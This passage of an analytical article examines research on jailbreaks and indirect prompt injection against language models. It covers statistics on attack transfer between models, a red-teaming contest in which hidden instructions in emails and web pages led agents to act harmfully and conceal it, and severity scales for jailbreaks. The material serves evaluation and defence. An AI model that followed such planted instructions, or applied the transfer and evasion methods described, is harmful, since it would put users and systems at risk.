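The distinction also matters when comparing attacks. In the tests by He and colleagues, Best-of-N averaged 81.3% over the five models with 100 calls, and TAP averaged 70.3%. For a claim about only those five models, the standard error of this 11-point lead is about 1.6 points, assuming independent errors, so Best-of-N is clearly ahead. But its results on individual models ranged from a 48.5-point lead on GPT-OSS-120B to a 30.5-point deficit on GPT-4o. For a claim about models in general, the standard error is about 14 points, which is too large to tell which attack is better.

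These calculations treat every model as a separate piece of evidence, which is often wrong for models from the same family. Such models may share training data, a design and methods of safety training, so an attack that exploits a weakness in one may well find the same weakness in the others. If the rates on n models all have a correlation of r with each other, they are as informative about the general average as

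n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. A long target list from a single family can therefore look like broad evidence while providing little more than a test of one model.

The strength of the resemblance varies. In He and colleagues' results, the success rates for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 were within 9 points of each other on 10 of the 11 attacks. The rates for the two GPT-OSS models differed by more than 10 points on 9 of the 11, and the Rainbow Teaming attack succeeded on 72.5% of requests to the smaller model and none to the larger. Half of the ten models that Fang and colleagues tested came from OpenAI, and these included both the highest and the lowest of the five averages given above.

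Researchers can keep a large family from dominating the average by using a group-balanced average, with each family as a group. Treating Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and GPT-4o as three families reduces Best-of-N's lead over TAP from 11 points to about 4. Grouping GPT-OSS with GPT-4o, because OpenAI made both, gives a lead of about 9. Since the grouping can change the lead this much, researchers should choose the groups before they see the success rates.

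## How often do attacks found on one model work on another?

Published transfer rates for recent models range from zero to more than 80%. The rates vary with the models, the attacks, and how researchers count transfers.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is a small study that clearly shows how counting affects the results. It uses 21 scenarios in which a language model does a routine job, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. A second language model tries to make the first one break a rule by writing part of the text it reads. The attacker had up to 15 tries per battle and saw the reply to each one. Three closed models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, served as both attacker and defender.

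From 945 battles, Jain and colleagues selected 62 that the attacker had won: 12 against Opus, 12 against GPT-5.4 and 38 against Gemini. They replayed each winning sequence of inputs, unchanged, three times on each of the three models. A trial ended at the first success or when the inputs ran out.

| Sequences found on | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
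| Opus 4.6 (12) | 16 of 36 (44.4%) | 5 of 36 (13.9%) | 3 of 36 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 (12) | 1 of 36 (2.8%) | 25 of 36 (69.4%) | 26 of 36 (72.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38) | 3 of 114 (2.6%) | 6 of 114 (5.3%) | 84 of 114 (73.7%) |

Sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials when replayed on the model where the attacker had found them, and in 11.8% on the other two models. They failed about a third of the time even on the original model, so a failure on a new model doesn't always mean the attack was specific to the old one.

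### Attacks found on the target itself

There are three ways to turn each column of the table into a single rate for the target. The pooled rate divides all successes on the target by all trials on it, whichever model the sequences were found on. The equal-source rate is the plain average of the three percentages in the column, so each source model counts equally. The leave-one-out rate drops the sequences found on the target and pools the rest.

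| Target | Pooled | Equal-source | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.4% | 29.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8% | 51.4% | 40.3% |

Only the leave-one-out rate measures transfer alone. Of the 20 successes on Opus, 16 came from sequences that the attacker had developed against Opus, so they are repeats of direct attacks. Excluding those sequences, 4 of 150 trials succeeded. Treating the pooled rate as a transfer rate would make Opus seem four times as vulnerable to attacks developed against other models as it was.

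Weighting the sources equally doesn't solve the problem, and it makes the problem worse for Opus. Opus's own sequences make up 19% of the trials in its pooled rate but get a third of the weight in its equal-source rate. Gemini's own sequences make up 61% of its trials, so equal weighting reduces their influence and lowers Gemini's rate.

The leave-one-out rates have a different weakness. Each target is tested on sequences from the other two models, so the pool differs for each target. The 38 sequences from Gemini rarely worked on Opus or GPT-5.4, which lowers the rates for those two models but can't affect Gemini's.

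The difference between targets is less clear when they are compared on the same sequences. The 12 sequences from GPT-5.4 worked far more often on Gemini than on Opus, but the 12 from Opus worked slightly more often on GPT-5.4 than on Gemini. Of Gemini's 29 leave-one-out successes, 26 came from the GPT-5.4 sequences. Twelve sequences is also a very small sample. Repeated trials of one sequence aren't independent, so Jain and colleagues resampled whole sequences to estimate the uncertainty. The 72.2% success rate from GPT-5.4 to Gemini had a 95% interval of 47% to 94%.

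The models also tended to fail in different scenarios. In the original battles, 24 of the attacker's 53 wins against Gemini came in three scenarios where Opus never failed. Nine of the 25 wins against Opus came in a scenario about protecting an earlier user's password, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini each failed only once in 15 battles. A sequence written for a scenario that the target handles well is unlikely to work, so some of the low transfer rates may reflect the mix of scenarios.

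In the original battles, the attacker could adapt to each reply. Compared with those attacks, replayed sequences that had worked on other models succeeded more often against Gemini (40.3% versus 16.8%), but less often against Opus (2.7% versus 7.9%) and GPT-5.4 (7.3% versus 9.5%). This comparison is rough because the replays covered a different mix of scenarios and used a more conservative test of success.

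A similar bias can arise when the attacker is a trained program. Gray Swan's Shade is an AI attacker that writes malicious instructions and hides them in material that other AI systems will read. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes results from Shade, urges caution in comparing models because Shade was trained against Claude models. Testing a Claude model with Shade is therefore closer to a direct attack, while results for other models also depend on how well Shade's methods transfer to them.

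### From one open-weight model to 45 others

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, developed jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tested them on 45 other models. The transfer rates therefore don't include direct attacks on the source model.

Each jailbreak came in two versions. The "high-value" version favours prompts that should work reliably on Qwen, while the "safety-sensitivity" version favours prompts for which small changes are more likely to alter Qwen's behaviour. These are the results for five of the targets:

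| Target | Type | High-value | Safety-sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 16.1% | 25.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 23.4% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 28.9% | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight | 34.1% | 48.3% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 3 9B | Open-weight | 36.3% | 51.5% | 43.9% |

All three closed models in this table have lower rates than both open-weight ones, but the two groups overlap in the full results. The average is 46.5% for the 36 open-weight targets and 31.6% for the nine closed ones. Gemini 3 Pro, at 47.5%, was easier to attack than 19 of the open-weight models. Llama 3.2 11B, at 24.0%, was harder to attack than every closed model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that providers' filters, model size and differences in safety training could explain the gap, but didn't test any of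 these explanations.

The rates also include some success from the starting prompts, which were already jailbreaks. Before any tuning, these prompts worked 21.4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 15.7% on Gemma 3 9B, so tuning on Qwen added about 20 and 28 percentage points. Wu and colleagues give no such baseline for the closed models, so it is unclear whether tuning on Qwen helped less against them or the starting prompts were weaker there.

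Wu and colleagues also tuned attacks separately on each open-weight target. On 17 of the 36 models, these direct attacks had a lower average success rate than attacks transferred from Qwen, even though direct attacks should have an advantage. On Qwen2.5-32B, for example, direct attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time and transferred ones 56.5%. The most likely explanation is that the tuning method works badly on some models. If so, a low success rate for a direct attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

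All of these rates depend on a judge that was given the target's reply but not the original request, so it could assess whether the reply was unsafe but not whether it gave the attacker what they asked for.

Older work gives another reason not to treat open-weight models as a single group. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared several attack methods under a limit on how unnatural the wording could be. In direct attacks, the strongest method succeeded on 96% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but on 63% with the older Llama 2 7B and 45% with Gemma 7B. When Boreiko and colleagues transferred attacks to GPT models and strong open-weight models, success rates stayed high on most targets, even under stricter limits on wording.

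### Do attacks transfer better in one direction?

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The models acted as agents that could use tools, edit code or operate a computer. Contestants hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

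After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran them on all 13 models and on two that hadn't been in the contest. The results differed greatly depending on where contestants had found the attack:

| Attacks found on | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
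| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, helped to analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, but not the other way round.

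Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training, and that other models share such weaknesses. But even without any such weakness, attacks would transfer more often from robust models to weak ones than the reverse, because far more prompts work on weak models. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, 50 work on a robust model, 400 on a weak one and 40 on both. Then 80% of the prompts that work on the robust model also work on the weak one (40 of 50), but only 10% of those that work on the weak model also work on the robust one (40 of 400).

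Keeping the target fixed and changing the source is more informative. Dziemian and colleagues found that a given target was generally more vulnerable to attacks found on robust models than to attacks found on weak ones, which suggests that attacks found on robust models are stronger. But there are other possible reasons. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so the 44 attacks found on it may come from scenarios that were easier on every model. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for the next, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated transfer.

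The replay study by Jain and colleagues only partly fits the pattern. Sequences from GPT-5.4 worked on the less robust Gemini in 72.2% of trials, while sequences from Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 5.3%. But sequences from Opus, the model on which attacks succeeded least often, worked on Gemini in only 8.3% of trials. If robustness were a single scale, an attack strong enough for Opus should usually have worked on Gemini. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if Opus has weaknesses that the other models mostly lack, such as its handling of the earlier user's password.

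### Which models are the easiest targets?

The contest also produced an overall rate for each target, from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. Unlike Jain and colleagues' leave-one-out rates, these include attacks that contestants had found on the target itself. Without those attacks, the rate for Opus would be at most about 1.7%. Its 2.5% rate represents about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them were not transfers, because at least half of the 44 attacks found on Opus worked again when Dziemian and colleagues reran them.

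This matters less for other comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 45%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest and so had none of its own attacks in the set, had a rate of 16%. With 41 scenarios and at most nine attacks for each, at most 369 attacks could have been found on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of them had succeeded again, the rate for the remaining attacks would be about 36%, so Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more resistant to this set of attacks.

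Wu and colleagues found the opposite, with jailbreaks that worked 47.5% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest tested whether agents would follow instructions hidden in documents, whereas Wu and colleagues tested whether models would answer harmful requests. A developer can improve one kind of resistance without improving the other, so the transfer rate for one kind of attack is a poor guide to the rate for another. Still, the Claude models were the most resistant in both studies, so some differences between developers seem to hold across kinds of attack.

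Published attacks can also be a misleading sample. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. Withholding the attacks that did transfer was a sensible precaution, but estimating transfer from Qwen to those closed models with the public set would give a rate near zero.

### Shared representations and shared training

One explanation for transfer is that different models represent text in similar ways. Before a model produces a reply, it turns its input into lists of numbers called internal representations. If two models' representations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in similar ways, a prompt that causes one model to represent a harmful request as harmless may do the same to the other.

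Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested this with 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. Jailbreaks transferred more often if they were strong on the source model, and if the source and target models had similar representations of harmless prompts. The correlation with similarity alone wouldn't prove much, because similar models have other things in common. But Angell and colleagues also made models more similar by training one to imitate another on harmless prompts only, and transfer increased. This is the best evidence for the explanation, although it comes entirely from open-weight models because researchers can't inspect the representations of closed ones.

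Whether the target belongs to the same family as the source seems to matter much less. In Wu and colleagues' results, the average transfer rate from Qwen2.5-14B works out to 47.6% for the ten other Qwen models and 46.1% for the 26 open-weight models from other families. A model's family is therefore a poor substitute for measuring similarity. This is consistent with Angell and colleagues, since models with the same name can differ a lot internally and models from rival companies can be alike.

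Another possible cause is shared training. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and developers then train them to follow instructions in similar ways. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that many models share weaknesses in instruction-following. They searched the successful attacks for near-identical wording and found five groups. The largest group had 63 attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

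A group like this shows that nearly the same text can work on many models, but it doesn't give a success rate, because the search left out failed attempts. Four of the five groups also each came from a single contestant. Dziemian and colleagues point out that contestants may have used similar wording because they already knew the same techniques. These results also don't separate the effect of instruction training from the effect of the text the models were first trained on.

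Boreiko and colleagues provide indirect evidence about that text. They compared attacks with a collection of a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and found that successful attacks on Llama 2 7B often used pairs of tokens that were rare or absent in the collection. If many models were trained on too little of the same unusual text, they might share the same gaps. But attacks on Llama 3.1 8B used more common pairs, so even two generations of one model family didn't share this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues also found that some altered images fooled image classifiers trained on separate halves of a dataset, which suggests that attacks can transfer without shared training data.

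### Attacks fitted too closely to their source

An attack can also fail to transfer because the attacker has tuned it to peculiarities of the source model. Zou and colleagues suspected this when transfer began to decline late in their search. Results from Wu and colleagues, who made two versions of each jailbreak, also fit this explanation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the source model, the high-value version succeeded 71.6% of the time and the safety-sensitivity version 48.4%, but the safety-sensitivity version did better on all 45 other models. They suggest that the high-value version may have overfitted to the source, though they didn't test the cause.

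This seems to conflict with Angell and colleagues' finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better, but the two studies compare different things. Angell and colleagues compared many kinds of jailbreak, and one may work well on its source model because it exploits a general weakness. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning the same starting prompts, and the extra success from tuning may come from details that matter only to the source model. A high success rate on the source model is therefore a good sign that the attack will transfer if the attacker didn't tune the prompt to that model, but a weaker sign after a long search.

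If overfitting is part of the problem, attackers should be able to improve transfer by developing attacks differently. In *Guiding not Forcing*, a paper presented at the language-processing conference ACL, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) modified an existing method and raised its overall transfer rate across a set of target models from 18.4% to 50.3%. A low transfer rate may therefore be due more to the attack than to the target, and a model that resists today's transferred attacks won't necessarily resist better ones.

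### Why image jailbreaks often fail to transfer

Some models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can alter an image so that the model complies with a harmful request. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open-weight models and found that such images reliably worked on the models used to develop them but hardly ever on others, even others that shared the same image-reading component or language model. Developing an image on several models at once didn't help unless those models were very similar to the target. Partial transfer occurred between nearly identical models, such as versions of one model saved at different points in its training. Many researchers had expected image jailbreaks to transfer, because altered images transfer well between image classifiers.

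These failures count against any simple claim that shared components lead to transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks that change the input, such as the words of a prompt, from attacks that change a model's internal representations. Two models can give the same answers while arranging their representations differently, so a change tailored to one model's arrangement may have no effect on the other. Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks are attacks of this second kind, and found that they can transfer when the models' representations are closely enough aligned. This fits both Angell's and Schaeffer's results, since similarity matters in each case, though image jailbreaks seem to need much more of it.

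Other attacks on the same kind of model do transfer. For example, Jia and colleagues' IAU-FOA usually worked on closed models too. But it makes a model misdescribe an image, which doesn't require getting past the model's safety training, so its success doesn't show that Schaeffer and colleagues were wrong about jailbreaks.

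## How do severity ratings count the models affected?

Transfer rates measure how often an attack works on other models, but not how much harm it could do there. AI companies and bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, therefore also rate the severity of jailbreaks. Two published ratings are modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. One, from the bug bounty programme 0DIN, adds points for each additional model and vendor that a jailbreak affects. The other, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doesn't count the models affected and is lower if other models already give the same help.

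### A score that rises with the number of models

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × S + 0.30 × Q)

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models affected and S the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works. Q is the average quality of the outputs, from 0 to 1. If an attacker can't redirect the jailbreak to other subjects, S is zero. 0DIN gives the example of a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces outputs with an average quality of 80%:

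10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

Vendors and models contribute 2.55 of these points, out of a possible 4. 0DIN includes them because it considers a jailbreak that works on ten models "fundamentally more dangerous" than one that works on a single model.

A jailbreak that works on only one model can still outscore one that works on every model. With five vendors and ten models on the list, going from one model to all ten adds 2.00 points for vendors and 1.35 for models, or 3.35 in total. A jailbreak that works on one model scores 6.65 if it covers every subject with perfect quality. One that works on all ten scores 6.10 if it can't be redirected and its outputs have a quality of 70%.

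The formula adds more points for a model from a new vendor (0.65 on this list) than for another model from a vendor already affected (0.15). This weighting makes sense if one company's models tend to share weaknesses, but the results from Wu and colleagues give that assumption little support, since their jailbreaks worked about as well outside the source model's family as within it.

Each model counts as either affected or not, so the formula has no term for how often the jailbreak works on it. But 0DIN requires submissions to be consistently reproducible, which should exclude jailbreaks that worked once by luck. It also excludes role-play jailbreaks, however many models they affect, because they can be varied endlessly.

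Affecting one more model can lower the score, because Q is an average. Suppose a jailbreak's outputs have a quality of 95% on seven models and 70% on an eighth from the same vendor as one of the others. If Q averages over the affected models, including the eighth reduces the quality points by 0.09. On a list of ten models, the extra 0.15 points for breadth would outweigh this, but on a list of 45 the eighth model would add only 0.03, so the total would fall. If Q instead averages over every model tested and failures count as zero, each failure lowers the score twice, once through M and again through Q. It is unclear from 0DIN's description of Q which method applies.

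### Models that are too easy to break

0DIN pays a bounty for a jailbreak only if it affects at least one model other than xAI's Grok, Mistral's models and Cohere's Command R. It found that these models break their own content policies too readily. A jailbreak that works on all of them but on no other model therefore earns nothing, even though it affects three vendors. The rule doesn't depend on whether a model's weights are public.

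In May 2026, 0DIN applied the rule only to the tests on illegal drugs and copyrighted text, where it excluded the three models from scoring. The later version covers every subject, but it is worded as a condition for entry. If the three models count towards the score once a jailbreak has met that condition, they can still add a lot. For example, with five vendors and ten models on the list, a jailbreak that affects one qualifying model would gain 1.95 points by also affecting one model from each of the three permissive vendors.

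### How the length of the list changes the score

0DIN also caps the number of vendors and models that it counts, and it has changed those caps. The page for its scoring software gave five vendors and ten models in May 2026. An undated copy of 0DIN's web page gives six and 15, and the version from November 2026 gives five and 45. If the caps serve as the denominators of V and M, the worked example scores differently under each version:

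| Version | Vendor cap | Model cap | Points from seven affected models | Score for the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software page, May 2026 | 5 | 10 | 1.05 | 6.95 |
| Web page, undated | 6 | 15 | 0.70 | 6.35 |
| Web page, November 2026 | 5 | 45 | 0.23 | 6.13 |

The jailbreak is the same in every row. Under the November cap, it would have to affect 32 models to earn as many points as it earned in May for affecting seven. A longer list makes sense because seven models out of 45 is a smaller share than seven out of ten. But scores from different months aren't comparable unless 0DIN recalculates the old ones.

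It is also unclear how the caps apply to someone who tests fewer models. 0DIN defines M as models affected divided by models evaluated. By that definition, a jailbreak that works on all seven models tested gets full marks, so a researcher could raise the score by not testing resistant models. 0DIN's calculator instead takes the number of affected models and a maximum, which is ten by default in the May version. This prevents selective testing from raising the score, but it treats every untested model as if it had resisted the attack.

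The same problem arises with subjects, which have more weight. The worked example has three subjects, but the November page lists five standard tests. Success on two subjects earns 2.0 points if there are three in total and 1.2 if there are five. That drop is larger than the drop in the score for seven models when the model cap rises from ten to 15.

### A scale that doesn't count models

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

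| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works on more hacking tasks or targets |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

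The sum of the four scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

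"Breadth" here refers to tasks, not models. A technique that helps with many kinds of hacking is broad even if it works on only one model, and a technique that exposes the same single vulnerability on every model scores zero. The closest term in 0DIN's formula is S, the share of subjects.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples from the draft at both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common way of attacking websites through their databases, rates CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

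Other models affect the severity rating only through capability gain. In its 30 June outline of the scale, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counts weaker AI models among existing tools. If those models can do what the jailbroken model does, the capability gain is low. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use or find.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of software. Suppose someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw at that time. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it, so the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the rating falls to CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

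The two systems can therefore rank a pair of jailbreaks in opposite orders. Suppose 0DIN applied its formula to hacking requests. A jailbreak that worked on all ten models and every subject, with a quality of 80%, would score 9.40. If free tools already gave the same help, Anthropic would rate it CJS-0. A second jailbreak that had the same quality and range of subjects but worked on only one model would score 6.05. If that model could do things no other tool could, Anthropic might rate the jailbreak CJS-4.

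0DIN and Anthropic both refuse to give credit for output that is easy to get elsewhere. 0DIN does this by disregarding a jailbreak that works only on Grok, Mistral and Command R. It makes this judgement once for each model, whereas Anthropic makes it for each output.

Anthropic's draft leaves open whether a model that attackers have to jailbreak counts as an existing tool. Suppose one new technique unlocks the same dangerous ability in ten equally capable models. If jailbroken models count, each company could point to the other nine and report a small capability gain, although nobody had access to the ability before the technique appeared. The jailbreaks that transfer best would then get the lowest ratings. Companies would avoid this by measuring capability gain against what attackers could do before they had the technique.

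### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic proposed the scale after a dispute over how serious a jailbreak of its own model was. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past some of those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

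The US government learned of the researchers' report and, on 12 June, barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify a recall. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It also said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments applied the same standard to every company, they would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models. It added that the government hadn't explained the national security concern in any detail in its letter.

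Anthropic's post of 30 June added that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could also write exploit code for the one vulnerability. The eight it named included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic concluded that the technique hadn't unlocked any ability unique to Mythos 5.

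The government lifted the restrictions that day, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 had also found the same vulnerabilities, so this fallback makes sense only if the danger lies in what Fable 5 can do that other models can't.

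Outside experts gave this account some support. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a report that Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to assess the document behind the government's decision. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her. The blog also quotes the argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model without this ability would be worse at fixing bugs. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but acknowledged that it knew very little about the specifics.

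The severity rating in this dispute depends heavily on how other models are treated. With a list of five vendors and ten models, a formula like 0DIN's would give 2.85 of the 4 points available for breadth if it counted Fable 5 and the eight named models as affected. Anthropic's scale gives a low rating because of the same results. Anthropic has the better argument here, because a model that answers an ordinary request hasn't been jailbroken. Its answer is part of the baseline, like the answers GPT-4 gave without a suffix in Zou and colleagues' tests.

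### Objections to Anthropic's reasoning

There is good evidence that other models could produce the outputs in this one report, but weaker evidence about what the same technique could have produced on other code. The other models only had to match results on minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic doesn't say what prompts they were given or how many attempts they had. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Since Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, a demonstration on easy vulnerabilities shows only the minimum that a jailbreak might unlock. To estimate the maximum, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find.

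Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It tested the competing models, reported the results and then proposed a scale on which such a jailbreak would rate low. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four axes a solid foundation, but warns that a framework owned by the companies it evaluates will face doubts about its credibility, as a scoring system run by software vendors would. It recommends giving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. An independent laboratory could also check the central claim, that other models could produce the disputed outputs, by giving several models the same tasks. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government centre, tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but testing those safeguards doesn't check that claim.

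Resilient Cyber also objects that a severity score ignores where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's live computer systems than on a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar weakness, because it rates how bad a flaw could be without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Counting the affected models wouldn't solve this, since a jailbreak that works on ten chatbots may matter less than one that works on a single model with access to critical systems.

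The baseline of existing tools rises whenever someone releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on Chrome in 50 of 410 runs, and Mythos did so in 56 of 410. If GLM-5.3 counts as an existing tool, jailbreaking a model like Mythos adds much less capability, even though no one has become safer.

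That result makes sense as a measure of how much additional harm one jailbreak makes possible, but it will mislead readers who take a lower rating to mean less danger overall. "Available" is also a matter of degree. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards, but running it at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. An attacker without those resources might still gain a lot from jailbreaking a model that a company runs for its customers. Reviewers therefore need to specify which attackers they mean before deciding what counts as an existing tool.

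### The industry's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with a similar design. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The objection that companies are rating their own models therefore still applies.

According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reviewers score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. None of the four scores measures how many models a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak earns the top score for scope if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of hacking. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

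Capability gain again matters most, and it limits how much the other scores can affect the result. A jailbreak that helps someone overwhelm a website with traffic may score zero, because attackers can already buy that service or use a less protected model. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that companies should still handle it under their usual policies.

The two ends of the capability scale use different comparisons. A jailbreak scores 0 if it offers nothing beyond existing tools, and 3 if the model becomes about as capable at hacking as it would be without safeguards. If another available model is equally capable, a jailbreak that removed every safeguard would meet both descriptions. The emphasis on existing tools suggests that 0 should take precedence, but explicit wording would prevent two reviewers from giving the same jailbreak opposite scores.

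## Is an attack on many models more significant than an attack on one?

0DIN's formula gives a jailbreak extra points for each additional model it affects, but Anthropic's scale doesn't. Which approach is better depends on what "significant" means. People may mean that an attack makes more harm possible, teaches researchers more about models, or is a harder test of a defence. Success on many models can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

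### How transfer can increase harm

A jailbreak that works on many models is harder to get rid of. Suppose ten companies' models are vulnerable. If nine companies block the attack within a day but the tenth takes three months, the attacker can keep using the jailbreak on the tenth company's model until then.

Transfer also lets an attacker prepare in private. Someone who develops an attack directly on a closed model has to send it many prompts that fail, and the provider can log these and suspend the account. An attacker who works on a downloaded model sends the target only the finished prompt. How much this helps depends on the transfer rate. If only 5% of prepared prompts work on the target, the attacker needs about 20 attempts on average for one success, and the provider may notice them.

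The number of models matters most when the victim chooses the model. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that users ask AI assistants to read. If those users are split evenly among five assistants, an attack that works on only one assistant can affect at most 20% of them, while an attack that works on all five can affect them all. With a jailbreak, the attacker chooses the model and may need only one that is capable enough.

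### The cheapest model that can do the job

FAR.AI's tests show how much an attacker can gain by choosing the right model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. In June and July 2026, they tried the attacks on four closed models with harmful requests in five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

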